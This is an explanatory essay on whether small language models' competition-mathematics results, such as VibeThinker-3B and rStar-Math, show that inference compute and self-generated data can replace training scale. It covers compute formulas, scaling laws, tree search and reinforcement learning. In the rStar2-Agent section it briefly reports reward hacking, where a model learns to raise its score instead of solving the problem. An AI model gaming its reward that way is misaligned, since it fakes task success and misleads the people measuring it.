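# Small models in competition mathematics and the balance between training compute and inference compute

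## The question and the background it needs

Competition mathematics is a standard test of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A model's size usually means its number of parameters, the values it learns in training. For years larger models tended to score higher, and laboratories spent money on building them. In June, *VibeThinker-3B* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reported a result that does not fit this pattern well. A model with 3 billion parameters, from the Chinese social media company Sina Weibo, scored 94.3% on the 2026 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students. DeepSeek V3.2, an older Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, scored 94.2%.

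The difference of 0.1 points is negligible, since the AIME has 30 problems a year and both models miss fewer than two on average. Xu and colleagues also took their rivals' scores from published reports and leaderboards, so the two models may not have been tested under the same conditions. But even a rough tie is remarkable when one model is 224 times the size of the other. On two harder sets of competition problems, the small model trails DeepSeek V3.2 by only about one point (89.3 to 90.2 on HMMT 2025) and two points (76.4 to 78.3 on IMO-AnswerBench). On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it trails by about 12 points (70.2 to 82.4).

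Do the results of small models in competition mathematics show that developers can improve capability by using more computation at answer time and model-written training data, instead of larger training runs? The answer depends on what each kind of computation costs and on what the scores measure.

### What it costs to train a model and to run it

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. (The web text collected for *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) contained 16 billion words, or 23 billion tokens.) Pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, adjusts the model's parameters until it predicts the next token well across a huge body of text. Post-training comes next. In one form, the model learns to imitate selected solutions. In another, reinforcement learning, it attempts problems itself,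 and the training strengthens whatever led to right answers. Xu and colleagues did only post-training, starting from the pretrained model Qwen2.5-Coder-3B. Inference means running a trained model, whether to answer a user or to write training data for another model.

Kaplan and colleagues worked out the two compute formulas that most of the field still uses. To process one token, a model multiplies each parameter by a number and adds the product to a running total. This forward pass takes two operations per parameter, or about 2N per token for a model with N parameters. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change and takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass. Training therefore takes about 6N operations per token, or 6ND for a run on D tokens.

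Here are both formulas for two dense models (models that use all their parameters on every token), each with 20 training tokens per parameter:

| | 3 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens (D) | 60 billion | 1.4 trillion | 23 |
| Training operations (6ND) | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 5.9 × 10²³ | 544 |
| Operations per generated token (2N) | 6 × 10⁹ | 1.4 × 10¹¹ | 23 |
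| Operations for a 10,000-token solution | 6 × 10¹³ | 1.4 × 10¹⁵ | 23 |

The larger model uses as much compute to write one solution as the smaller model uses to write 23 of the same length. The gap in training compute is much wider, because the larger model has more parameters and is also trained on more text. A model's total inference compute matches its training compute only after it has processed three times as many tokens as it was trained on. For the 3-billion-parameter model, that is 180 billion tokens, or 18 million solutions of 10,000 tokens each.

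The formulas are approximations, and they need adjusting for the many large models that are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters on any one token. For these models, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, counts only the active parameters as N in 6ND. DeepSeek-Coder-V2, for example, has 236 billion parameters, of which 21 billion are active. DeepSeek V3.2 is also a mixture of experts, so its compute per token is much less than 224 times that of VibeThinker-3B.

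The 2N figure also understates the compute a small model uses because it leaves out the work of looking back over the text so far. In Kaplan and colleagues' fuller formula, that work equals 2N once the text is twelve times as long, in tokens, as the model is wide (the width is how many numbers represent each token inside the model). Models with 3 billion parameters are typically 2,000 to 3,000 wide, so they reach this point between 24,000 and 36,000 tokens. Xu and colleagues ran reinforcement learning with room for 64,000 tokens, so a small model near the end of its longest solutions uses much more compute per token than 2N suggests.

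### The Chinchilla law

Suppose a laboratory has a fixed training budget. Should it build a larger model, or give a smaller one more text? Kaplan and colleagues favored size: with ten times the compute, they would have made the model 5.5 times larger and used only 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and concluded that the two should grow in equal proportion. They fitted this formula to the results:

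$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The middle term is the loss added because the model has only N parameters, and the last term is the loss added because it was trained on only D tokens.

To test their conclusion, Hoffmann and colleagues spent the compute budget of Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, on one with 70 billion and over four times the data. They called it Chinchilla, and the formula has since taken its name. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, where Gopher had scored 60.0%. (It did worse than Gopher in four of the subjects. College mathematics and formal logic were among them.)

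The constants in the original paper were wrong, partly from rounding and partly because the fitting program had stopped too early. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from a published plot and refitted the formula. They got E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366, which puts the best ratio at about 20 tokens per parameter, the same as Chinchilla's.

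These constants give a loss of 2.30 for the smaller model in the table and 1.97 for the larger one. This means the smaller model gives the true next token a probability of about 10%, and the larger one about 14% (as geometric averages). Even with unlimited data, the smaller model's loss would not fall below 2.06, because its middle term would remain. The exact numbers are specific to one dataset and to the training methods of 2022, so I would not rely on the second decimal.

 

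Even with that caveat, if loss on general text determined AIME scores, no 3-billion-parameter model trained this way could match a well-trained 70-billion-parameter model, however much text it was trained on.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is best only for reaching the lowest loss on a fixed training budget. A company that expects heavy use of its model has a reason to overtrain, or train a small model on more text than that ratio prescribes. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on 15 trillion tokens, or 1,875 per parameter. By the 6ND estimate, that run took 7.2 × 10²³ operations, more than Chinchilla's, though the model is about a ninth of Chinchilla's size. A small model may therefore have taken a lot of compute to train.

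### Why forecasters count training compute

Training compute combines parameters and data in a single number, and outsiders can often estimate it from a developer's hardware and the length of the run. Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls smoothly as training compute grows, and that some of their trends held across more than seven orders of magnitude. Jaime Sevilla, the director of Epoch AI, said in an interview with Filan, *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI*, that scale is one of the best available predictors of performance and that training compute is the best measure of scale. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) adds that developers report pretraining compute more consistently than any other resource.

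Benchmark scores loosely support this. Denain (2025), in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, found that scores on the hardest level of MATH, an older set of competition problems, rose by about 17 percentage points with each tenfold increase in training compute. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the compute behind frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At Denain's rate, that would correspond to about 12 points a year. But the trend was much noisier in mathematics than in science, newer models beat older ones with equal compute, and Denain had no compute estimates for many of the top performers, including OpenAI's o1. Ruan (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, had fitted a single law to about 100 public models by letting model families differ in how efficiently they turn compute into capability.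 A small model that scores far above the trend might therefore belong to a very efficient family.

### One attempt, many attempts and a vote

A language model normally picks each token partly at random, so repeated attempts at one problem differ. Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt is correct. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct, and if each succeeds with probability p, independently of the others,

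$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

If a model solves a problem in 30% of attempts, ten independent attempts will include at least one correct answer with probability 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. A person or program still has to identify which answer is correct.

The simplest way to choose one answer from many attempts is majority voting, which takes the final answer that comes up most often. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) tested it with up to 40 attempts per problem, and accuracy kept rising. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, which went from 56.5% to 74.4% on grade-school word problems with 40 attempts. Voting can work even when the model is usually wrong. If three attempts in ten give the right answer and the other seven all give different wrong ones, the right answer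 wins. But if four of those seven make the same mistake, that wrong answer wins, and if the model is more likely to give it than the right one, more attempts make voting more likely to fail. Pass@10 is 97% in both cases because the model is right 30% of the time in each.

Averages over a whole benchmark can also mislead. If a model solves one problem 60% of the time and never solves another, its average pass@1 is 30%, as before, but its average pass@10 is only 50%, because extra attempts don't help with the second problem. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this in its forecasts.

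VibeThinker-3B's 94.3% is a pass@1 score, averaged over 64 runs without selecting the best attempts. However, writing a long solution also uses inference compute.

### What the three benchmarks ask

The AIME has 15 questions and lasts three hours. Every answer is an integer from 0 to 999, so marking only requires comparing two integers. The Mathematical Association of America (MAA) invites at least the top 2.5% of scorers on one qualifying contest and the top 5% on another. It sets two versions of the AIME a year, and AI researchers usually combine them into one set of 30 problems, each worth about 3.3 percentage points of the total score.

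HMMT is a student tournament run from Harvard and MIT. Its February round has individual tests in algebra, geometry and combinatorics, with ten problems and 50 minutes for each. HMMT's *Testing Information* puts the difficulty between the middle of the AIME and a national olympiad. The answers are single values but often not integers, and a fraction or a root can be written in many equivalent ways. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a program that turns each answer into a symbolic expression and checks whether it equals the official one. A language model also checks each answer, and people inspect the cases where the two results differ. Each model gets four attempts per question, and its score is the average. On the 2025 contests the top 1% of human entrants scored 84.4% on the AIME and 66.8% on HMMT. The problem sets vary a little, and the February 2026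 version that *USA* (2026) describes has 33 problems.

IMO-AnswerBench is larger and mostly harder. Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*. They chose 400 problems from past olympiads, 100 each in algebra, combinatorics, geometry and number theory, at four levels that run from pre-olympiad to the hardest International Mathematical Olympiad problems. To keep models from repeating memorized solutions, they changed numbers, renamed objects, added irrelevant details or reformulated the whole problem. They also reworked some proof problems so that each had a short answer. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro marks each final answer by comparing it with the official one, and its marks matched those of human markers on 791 of 800 solutions.

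None of the three benchmarks gives marks for a proof, so a lucky guess or a right answer from a faulty argument earns full credit.

### Three meanings of "shifting the balance"

A shift from training to inference can mean any of three things. The simplest is that someone with a hard problem runs a small model for longer, or many times, instead of running a large one once. Whether this saves compute depends on how many attempts the small model needs. If 23 attempts by a 3-billion-parameter model take as much compute as one attempt by a 70-billion-parameter model, then a small model that needs 1,000 attempts to match the large one uses 43 times as much compute per problem.

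A laboratory can also shift money from pretraining to running models that write solutions for later training, without necessarily reducing its total spending. Xu and colleagues relied heavily on this approach. Strong "teacher" models wrote several solutions to each problem, and the small model later learned from its own attempts. Generating these solutions is inference, but it counts toward the training compute of the model that learns from them.

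The remaining meaning concerns which quantity an outsider should use to predict what a model can do. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends reporting capability as a function of inference compute, rather than as one score at one budget. The question also matters for law. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviews the compute thresholds in existing rules, including the EU AI Act's, and finds that all of them count training compute and none imposes a duty tied to inference.

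These shifts can happen separately. A laboratory could spend half its budget on generating solutions while total training compute still predicted capability as well as before.

### Four views

Four explanations of the small models' scores have different implications for how far the result will generalize. The first is that search at answer time and self-generated data can replace model size, so large training runs are becoming optional. The second, held by Xu and colleagues, is that reasoning fits into a few billion parameters but broad knowledge does not, which would explain the twelve-point gap on science questions. The third, more skeptical explanation is that small models depend on the training compute of large ones, because they learn from solutions that stronger models produced. The fourth is that training and inference compute are complements, meaning each makes the other more valuable,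 so a developer with a larger budget should spend more on both.

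## The view that search and self-generated data can replace model size

This view starts from the fact that checking an answer is often easier than finding one. Suppose a small model solves a hard problem once in fifty attempts. If a checker can identify the correct attempt, the model has in effect solved the problem. A developer can then train the model on that attempt so that it needs fewer attempts on similar problems, and repeat the cycle without building a larger model.

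Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft Research Asia made this argument prominent in January 2025 with *rStar-Math*. They started with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model that solved none of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME, and ended with a system that solved 16. Small models have since done much better, but Guan and colleagues measured the effects of training and search separately, so their results still show where the gains came from.

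### A verifier worth a thirtyfold larger model

Part of the idea goes back to an OpenAI paper, *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) collected 8,500 grade-school word problems, now known as GSM8K, and trained GPT-3 models of several sizes to solve them. Extending the trend naively, they estimated that a model would need 10¹⁶ parameters to solve 80% of the problems through size alone, about 57,000 times as many as the largest GPT-3.

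Cobbe and colleagues trained a second model, a verifier, to estimate the probability that a given solution is correct. The first model wrote 100 solutions to each training problem, a program marked each one right or wrong by its final answer, and the verifier learned to predict the marks. On a new problem, the first model again wrote 100 solutions and the verifier chose one. With the verifier, a 6-billion-parameter model slightly outperformed a 175-billion-parameter model that answered once. They estimated that the verifier helped about as much as a 30-fold increase in model size.

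This method needed fewer parameters but more compute per problem. By the 2N formula, 100 solutions from the 6-billion-parameter model take 3.4 times as much compute as one solution of the same length from the larger model, and adding a 6-billion-parameter verifier about doubles that.

The method's accuracy rose as the model wrote more solutions per problem, up to about 400, and then fell, probably because a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong solution that the verifier rates highly. Cobbe and colleagues also found that a large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier, which would be a disadvantage for small models. *TinyGSM* (2023) reported the opposite on the same kind of problem. A 125-million-parameter generator with a 1.3-billion-parameter verifier scored 76.1%, compared with 71.7% for the reverse pairing. Whether the generator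 or the verifier needs to be large seems to depend on how they were trained.

Another weakness of a verifier that learns only from final answers is that it gets the same signal from a sound solution as from a flawed one that reaches the right number by luck. Process reward models are meant to fix this by scoring each step of a solution. They need labels for the steps, and human labeling is slow and expensive, so Guan and colleagues got the labels from search instead.

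### How the tree search works

The group had already tried search without training. *Mutual Reasoning Makes Smaller LLMs Stronger Problem-Solvers* (2024) introduced rStar, which added a tree search to existing small models. With rStar, one of these models scored 48.6% on MATH-500, a 500-problem sample of the MATH benchmark. rStar-Math later scored 90.0% on the same problems, but it used a different base model and added training.

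Both systems use Monte Carlo tree search, the method that DeepMind's AlphaGo used for the game of Go. The problem sits at the root of the tree, every node below it is one step of a solution, and a path from the root to a final answer is a complete solution. The search builds this tree in repeated passes, or rollouts. Each rollout goes through four stages:

1. Selection: starting at the root, the program follows the most promising steps found so far.
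2. Expansion: the model writes several candidates for the next step (usually eight).
3. Rollout proper: the solution continues, step by step, to a final answer.
4. Back-propagation: every step on the path gains one point if the answer was right and loses one if it was wrong.

To decide which step is most promising, the program uses a formula called UCT, short for upper confidence bounds for trees:

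$$\text{UCT}(s)=\frac{q(s)}{N(s)}+c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N_{\text{parent}}(s)}{N(s)}}$$

Here q(s) is the step's running total of points, N(s) is the number of times the search has visited it, and N_parent(s) is the number of visits to the step before it. The first term is the step's average points per visit, which Guan and colleagues call its Q-value. The second term is large for steps with few visits, and the constant c, which they set to 2, controls its weight.

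For example, suppose ten rollouts have reached a point with two possible next steps. Eight took step A and got six right answers and two wrong ones, so A has a Q-value of 0.5 and a UCT of 1.57. The other two took step B and got one right and one wrong, so B has a Q-value of 0 but a UCT of 2.15. The next rollout tries B, despite A's better record. If it gets a wrong answer, B's UCT drops to 1.45 and A's rises to 1.59, so the search returns to A.

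Each step consists of a short explanation, written as a comment, and some Python code. The program runs the code with the code from all earlier steps and throws the step away if it fails. This catches broken algebra calls and undefined variables, and Python does the arithmetic without slips. But running the code is a weak check on reasoning. In one sample solution that Guan and colleagues print, on the roots of a cubic equation, the main argument is entirely in the comments and the final line of code just prints the number 3, so the code would have run equally well with a wrong number.

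### A model that ranks steps

After enough rollouts, steps that tend to lead to right answers have high Q-values. Earlier researchers had used these values as training targets for a process reward model, but Guan and colleagues thought they were too noisy. Sixteen rollouts are enough to distinguish a good step from a bad one, but not to determine that one good step should score 0.7 and another 0.6.

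They therefore trained what they call a process preference model, which only has to rank steps. At each point in a solution they took the two candidates with the highest Q-values, provided that these led to right answers, and the two with the lowest, provided that these led to wrong ones. That gives four pairs of a good step y⁺ and a bad step y⁻, nearly always with the same steps before them. For each problem x, training minimizes the average over the pairs of

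$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y^{+})-r(x,y^{-})\big)$$

where r is the model's score, between −1 and 1, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If the model gives both steps the same score, the loss is 0.69. If it gives the good step 1 and the bad step −1, the loss falls to 0.13. Only the difference between the scores enters the formula, so nobody has to supply a correct value for any step.

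A new problem has no answer key, so the system uses the preference model to evaluate its work instead. The 7-billion-parameter solver proposes 32 candidates for each step, the preference model scores them, and the system returns the complete solution with the highest score.

### Four rounds of self-training

Guan and colleagues collected 747,000 problems with known final answers, mostly from two public datasets. In each round they ran the tree search on all of them, kept the two correct solutions with the highest average Q-values for each problem, and trained both the solver and the preference model on the results. They restarted the solver from the original Qwen model every time, so only the data carried over from one round to the next.

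From the third round, the preference model helped guide the search for training solutions. In the fourth, problems still unsolved after 16 rollouts got another 64 and, if necessary, 128. By the end, the search had found correct solutions to 90% of the problems. Guan and colleagues checked 20 of the rest by hand and found that the answer key was wrong for 19, so they stopped the search.

| Round | Model that wrote the training solutions | Olympiad-level training problems solved | New solver alone, AIME 2024 | With search, AIME 2024 |
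|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 0.0% | |
| 1 | DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, 236 billion parameters | 21.0% | 3.3% | 10.0% |
| 2 | Solver from round 1 | 56.0% | 10.0% | 43.3% |
| 3 | Solver from round 2 | 62.2% | 16.7% | 46.7% |
| 4 | Solver from round 3 | 80.6% | 26.7% | 50.0% |

The search column gives the score when the system writes 16 solutions to each problem and the preference model chooses one. With 64 solutions the final score was 53.3%.

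### How much came from training and how much from search

By the simplest accounting, search and training on the generated data contributed about equally. Training raised the model's score from 0 to 8 problems out of 30, searching over 16 solutions added 7, and expanding the search to 64 solutions added 1 more.

That accounting understates the preference model's contribution. In another experiment, Guan and colleagues paired the weak solver from round 1, which gets 3.3% alone, with the preference model from each round. Its AIME score rose from 10.0% to 26.7%, 33.3% and 43.3%. With the best preference model, the weak solver solved 13 problems and the final solver solved 15. Three more rounds of training therefore helped the solver get only two more problems when it used that preference model, compared with seven more on its own.

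Search also helped smaller solvers. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on the same solutions scored 13.3% alone and 46.7% with search. This is good evidence that the solver's size matters little, and it agrees with *TinyGSM* rather than with Cobbe and colleagues. But the judge still had 7 billion parameters and was also a product of the four rounds, so much of the apparent gain from computation at answer time depends on earlier training.

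The extra solutions soon stopped helping much, except on a set of college problems, where accuracy kept rising steadily. Going from 8 to 64 solutions moved the MATH score from 89.4% to 90.0%, and going from 16 to 64 left the score on the AMC, an easier contest, at 87.5%. Eight of the 14 missed AIME problems were geometry questions that, according to Guan and colleagues, required visual understanding, so no amount of search would have solved them. The one-problem gain on the AIME from 16 to 64 solutions is too small to mean much, because a score near 50% on 30 problems has a standard error of about nine points.

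Search also took a lot of inference compute. Each AIME solution took an average of 15,693 generated tokens, so generating 64 solutions took about a million tokens per problem, not counting the preference model's compute. The later section on exchange rates compares this with running a larger model.

### Which parts of the method mattered

Guan and colleagues tested their training data by training the same Qwen model on several alternatives. These are its scores without search:

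| Training solutions | MATH | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| MetaMath (written with GPT-4) | 55.2% | 3.3% |
| NuminaMath-CoT (written with GPT-4) | 69.6% | 10.0% |
| The round-3 solver's own correct solutions, chosen at random | 72.4% | 10.0% |
| The solver's own solutions, ranked by a model that scores whole solutions | 73.4% | 13.3% |
| The solver's own solutions from tree search | 78.4% | 26.7% |

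The third row may matter most for this view. A 7-billion-parameter model's own solutions, filtered only for correct answers, were at least as useful as GPT-4's. Tree search then improved them. Part of that improvement may come from more attempts, since the search used up to 128 extra rollouts on the hardest problems, while the ranking method in the fourth row chose from 32 samples.

rStar-Math's final solver did not beat a conventionally trained one on every benchmark. Qwen's own instruction-tuned version of the same model scored 82.6% on MATH in a single attempt, four points higher than the final solver, though it did much worse on the AIME.

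The comparison of reward models is harder to interpret. Choosing the best of 16 solutions with a model that scores only whole solutions gave 26.7% on the AIME, the same as the solver's score in one attempt. Tree search gave 46.7% with a process reward model trained directly on Q-values and 50.0% with the preference model. The gain from 26.7% to 46.7% can't be attributed to scoring steps alone, because the system also began to search a tree instead of sampling whole solutions. The comparison has no run in which the preference model ranks independently sampled solutions. The difference between scoring steps and ranking them is one AIME problem.

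Cinquin and Pleiss (2025), in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, came closer to isolating the effect of tree search. They paired Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct with a process reward model from the same family and compared tree search with choosing the best of several independent solutions. Tree search used more compute and brought no statistically significant improvement. The reward model's scores became less reliable as solutions got longer, and tree search depends on those scores at every step. The study used only 23 problems, so it could have missed a moderate benefit, and its reward model wasn't the one from rStar-Math. Still, the result casts doubt on whether tree search helps much unless the reward model is unusually good.

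### Whether a larger model did the teaching

Guan and colleagues wrote that they had achieved all this "without distillation from superior models", and they kept the phrase in the version published at the International Conference on Machine Learning. Taken literally, the phrase is wrong about round 1, because the solver's first training data came from DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct. That model has 236 billion parameters and was superior at that point, scoring 75.3% on MATH compared with 58.8% for the Qwen model.

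The bootstrap round also used the most compute. It took about two weeks on 80 Nvidia H100 chips, or 1,120 chip-days. Guan and colleagues report three days each for the next two rounds and a week for the last, which comes to about 780 chip-days on A100s, an older and slower chip. Running the large model in the bootstrap round therefore took well over half of the compute for generating data.

GPT-4 contributed too. It wrote new competition problems modeled on existing ones, then solved each ten times, and Guan and colleagues kept a problem if at least three of the solutions agreed. For these problems GPT-4's answers served as the key against which the small model's attempts were marked. (They later dropped the synthetic problems on which fewer than half of the attempts matched the key.)

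Yet the large model's skill can't explain the final result. Without any search, the 7-billion-parameter solver from round 4 beat DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct on five of seven benchmarks, including the AIME (26.7% vs. 13.3%) and MATH (78.4% vs. 75.3%), but scored lower on the AMC and GSM8K. A model that only imitated DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct would be unlikely to double its AIME score, and by round 4 the training solutions came from the small model.

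It would be fairer to claim that the small model started with help from a stronger model and then surpassed it. Whether it needed that help is unknown, because Guan and colleagues report no run that began with the Qwen model's own solutions. A section below covers the wider dependence of small models on large ones.

### The comparison with o1

rStar-Math's main claim was that small models could "rival or even surpass" OpenAI's o1, the first widely known model to write long chains of reasoning before answering. rStar-Math scored 53.3% on the AIME by choosing among 64 attempts, while o1-preview, an early version of o1, scored 44.6% with a single attempt, according to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024). When o1-preview also had 64 attempts and took a majority vote, it scored 56.7%, one problem more than rStar-Math.

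The full o1 was well ahead. OpenAI reported 74.4% with one attempt, 83.3% with a vote among 64 attempts, and 93% when a learned scoring function chose among 1,000. Guan and colleagues instead compared their system with o1-preview and o1-mini. They listed o1-mini at 56.7%, well below the 70.0% in OpenAI's announcement of that model (OpenAI, 2024). The lower figure equals o1-preview's voting score, so someone may have copied the wrong number.

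rStar-Math compares better on MATH, where it and o1-mini both scored 90.0% and o1 scored 94.8%. Overall, rStar-Math did not match o1, but it roughly matched o1-preview when both had 64 attempts, which was an impressive result for a 7-billion-parameter solver in January 2025.

### How the same group changed its method

Seven months later, several of the same researchers published a successor, *rStar2-Agent* (Shang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). It uses reinforcement learning, without tree search or a model that scores steps, to train Qwen3-14B-base, a 14-billion-parameter model. The model writes a whole solution, can run Python code and read the output along the way, and receives a reward of 1 if its final answer is right and 0 otherwise.

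Before reinforcement learning, the model was trained only to follow instructions and use tools, and it scored 3.3% on AIME 2024. Three stages of reinforcement learning raised its score to 72.1%, then 77.0%, then 80.6%, all in single attempts. The full o1 had scored 74.4%. The training took a week on 64 AMD MI300X chips.

The compute needed to answer a problem also fell. The new model generated an average of 9,340 tokens per AIME problem, while rStar-Math needed about a million for its best score. The new model has twice the parameters, but by the 2N formula it still used less than a fiftieth of the compute. Part of the progress came from the newer and larger base model, Qwen3-14B-base, rather than the method. Qwen's own reasoning version of that base model scores 79.3%.

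Shang and colleagues rejected rewards on individual steps because they need a separate model and careful tuning, and because they invite reward hacking, in which a model learns to raise its score instead of solving the problem. They also worried that step scores would discourage useful exploration early in training. The Chinese company DeepSeek had reached similar conclusions while developing its R1 model, which scored 79.8% on AIME 2024, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports that the R1 team tried process reward models, which score individual steps, but found it hard to define a step in general reasoning or to tell whether one was correct. The team also tried Monte Carlo tree search and abandoned it, partly because the model that guides the search was hard to train.

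Search, in the broad sense of trying many solutions and keeping what works, still happens during training. rStar2-Agent generated about 8.4 million solutions over 510 training steps, with 512 problems per step and 32 attempts at each. When a user then gives the model a problem, it makes only one attempt. This supports the claim that self-generated data can replace model size, but weakens the claim that search at answer time can. VibeThinker-3B's AIME score fits the same pattern.

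Tree search may still be useful during training. *DeepSearch* (2025) added Monte Carlo tree search to the reinforcement learning of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. After 50 additional training steps, the model averaged 62.95% on six mathematics benchmarks, slightly more than the 61.78% that ordinary training reached after 325.

The finding that most challenges this view is that the model in Shang and colleagues' own training run stopped improving after step 510, then collapsed with further training. They tried longer solutions, more calls to Python, more random sampling and other remedies, but none worked. They guessed that reinforcement learning, at least as they ran it, can't reliably push reasoning beyond what a model acquired in pretraining. If so, self-generated data brings out ability the model already gained in pretraining, and a developer who wants more would need better pretraining.

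But that ceiling can't have been due to parameter count alone. The 14-billion-parameter model scored 52.7% on the February 2025 HMMT problems, and VibeThinker-3B, with about a fifth of the parameters, has since scored 89.3% on HMMT 2025. VibeThinker-3B had a different base model, different training methods and stronger teacher models.

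## The view that reasoning fits in a small model and knowledge does not

Xu and colleagues conclude from VibeThinker-3B's mathematics scores that different abilities need parameters for different reasons, not that parameter count hardly matters any more. They call this the Parametric Compression-Coverage Hypothesis. Solving a problem with a checkable answer takes a limited set of skills: searching for an approach, keeping to the constraints, finding errors and combining steps. The same skills apply to many problems, so training can compress them into a small "reasoning core". Learning one university's founding year, however, doesn't help a model give another's, so a model that has to answer questions on every subject needs enough parameters to store the facts of each.

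If reasoning fits in a small model and knowledge does not, small models should catch up with large ones on problems whose answers can be checked but stay behind on questions that depend on broad knowledge. Developers would still need large models for that knowledge, and Xu and colleagues say their own model doesn't replace a general-purpose one.

### How the training works

The group first tried its recipe on a model half the size, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, to produce VibeThinker-1.5B. *Tiny Model, Big Logic* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports that this post-training raised the model's score from 4.3% to 74.4% on AIME 2025 and from 0.6% to 50.4% on HMMT 2025. The paper puts the cost at $7,800, for about 3,900 hours on Nvidia H800 chips. For both VibeThinker models, fine-tuning first teaches the model many different ways to solve a problem, and reinforcement learning then strengthens the ways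 that work.

For the 3-billion-parameter model, Xu and colleagues started with mathematics problems that had trusted answers and programming problems that came with tests. They rewrote these into new problems and had strong teacher models solve each one several times. They used the most common answer as the answer key, then kept several correct solutions to each problem, with all the intermediate reasoning, so that the small model would train on more than one approach.

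Fine-tuning had two stages. The first made five passes through the whole collection, which included science questions and ordinary conversation. The second made two passes through a much harder subset, which contained only solutions of at least 5,000 tokens to problems that VibeThinker-1.5B had failed in at least six of eight attempts.

During fine-tuning, Xu and colleagues regularly saved copies of the model, or checkpoints, and tested them in each subject. For each subject they selected the checkpoint with the best pass@k, not necessarily the best pass@1, and then merged the selected checkpoints by combining their parameters. For VibeThinker-1.5B they had taken a plain average of four checkpoints, one each for algebra, geometry, calculus and statistics. They preferred pass@k because reinforcement learning can only strengthen solutions that the model sometimes produces. Suppose one checkpoint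 always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the rest, while another solves each problem in 40% of attempts. The first has the higher pass@1, but the second produces correct solutions for reinforcement learning to strengthen on every problem.

In the reinforcement learning that follows, the model makes a group of attempts at each problem, and a checker gives each attempt a reward of 1 or 0. The standard method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, sets how strongly training encourages or discourages that attempt. Xu and colleagues multiply the advantage by a weight that depends on p, the fraction of the group's attempts that were correct:

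$$w(p)=e^{-\gamma D(p)},\qquad D(p)=p\ln\frac{p}{0.5}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{0.5}$$

D measures how far the results are from an even split. It ranges from 0, when half the attempts are correct and the weight is 1, to 0.69, when all or none are correct. The constant γ controls how sharply the weight falls as D rises. With γ = 5, a problem that the model solves in one attempt out of ten has a weight of 0.16. Under GRPO alone, the single correct attempt in that group would have an advantage of 3, compared with 1 for a correct attempt in an evenly split group. The weight reduces the 3 to about 0.5, so training concentrates on problems that the model solves about half the time.

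Xu and colleagues trained the larger model on mathematics, then code, then science. Starting with a short limit on solution length and raising it later had helped VibeThinker-1.5B, but it hurt the larger model. The early limit cut off good long solutions and the damage was hard to undo, so they allowed 64,000 tokens from the start.

Once the model was accurate in mathematics, they also rewarded brevity. Each correct solution i, of length L_i, has a brevity score s_i = 1/L_i, and its reward changes from 1 to

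$$r'_i = 1 + 0.2\cdot\frac{s_i-\bar{s}}{\max_j|s_j-\bar{s}|}$$

where s̄ is the average score of the correct solutions. If three correct solutions have 10,000, 20,000 and 40,000 tokens, their rewards become 1.20, 0.96 and 0.84. Wrong solutions still get 0, so a short wrong answer never beats a long right one. The adjustments add up to zero, which leaves the group's average reward unchanged.

Training a model on one subject after another can erode what it learned earlier. Xu and colleagues therefore collected correct solutions from the checkpoints saved after the mathematics, code and science stages, and fine-tuned a single model on them. This step is called self-distillation because the teachers are versions of the same model. They favored solutions that the student model considered fairly improbable, because it would learn little from solutions it would have written anyway. A final round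 of reinforcement learning made the model better at following instructions.

### The results beside larger and similar models

These are single-attempt scores from Xu and colleagues, in percent:

| Model | Parameters | AIME 2026 | HMMT 2025 | IMO-AnswerBench | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VibeThinker-3B | 3 billion | 94.3 | 89.3 | 76.4 | 70.2 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4 billion | 84.0 | 73.8 | 48.7 | 76.2 |
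| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus | 14 billion | 73.6 | 50.3 | 46.2 | 81.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671 billion | 94.2 | 90.2 | 78.3 | 82.4 |
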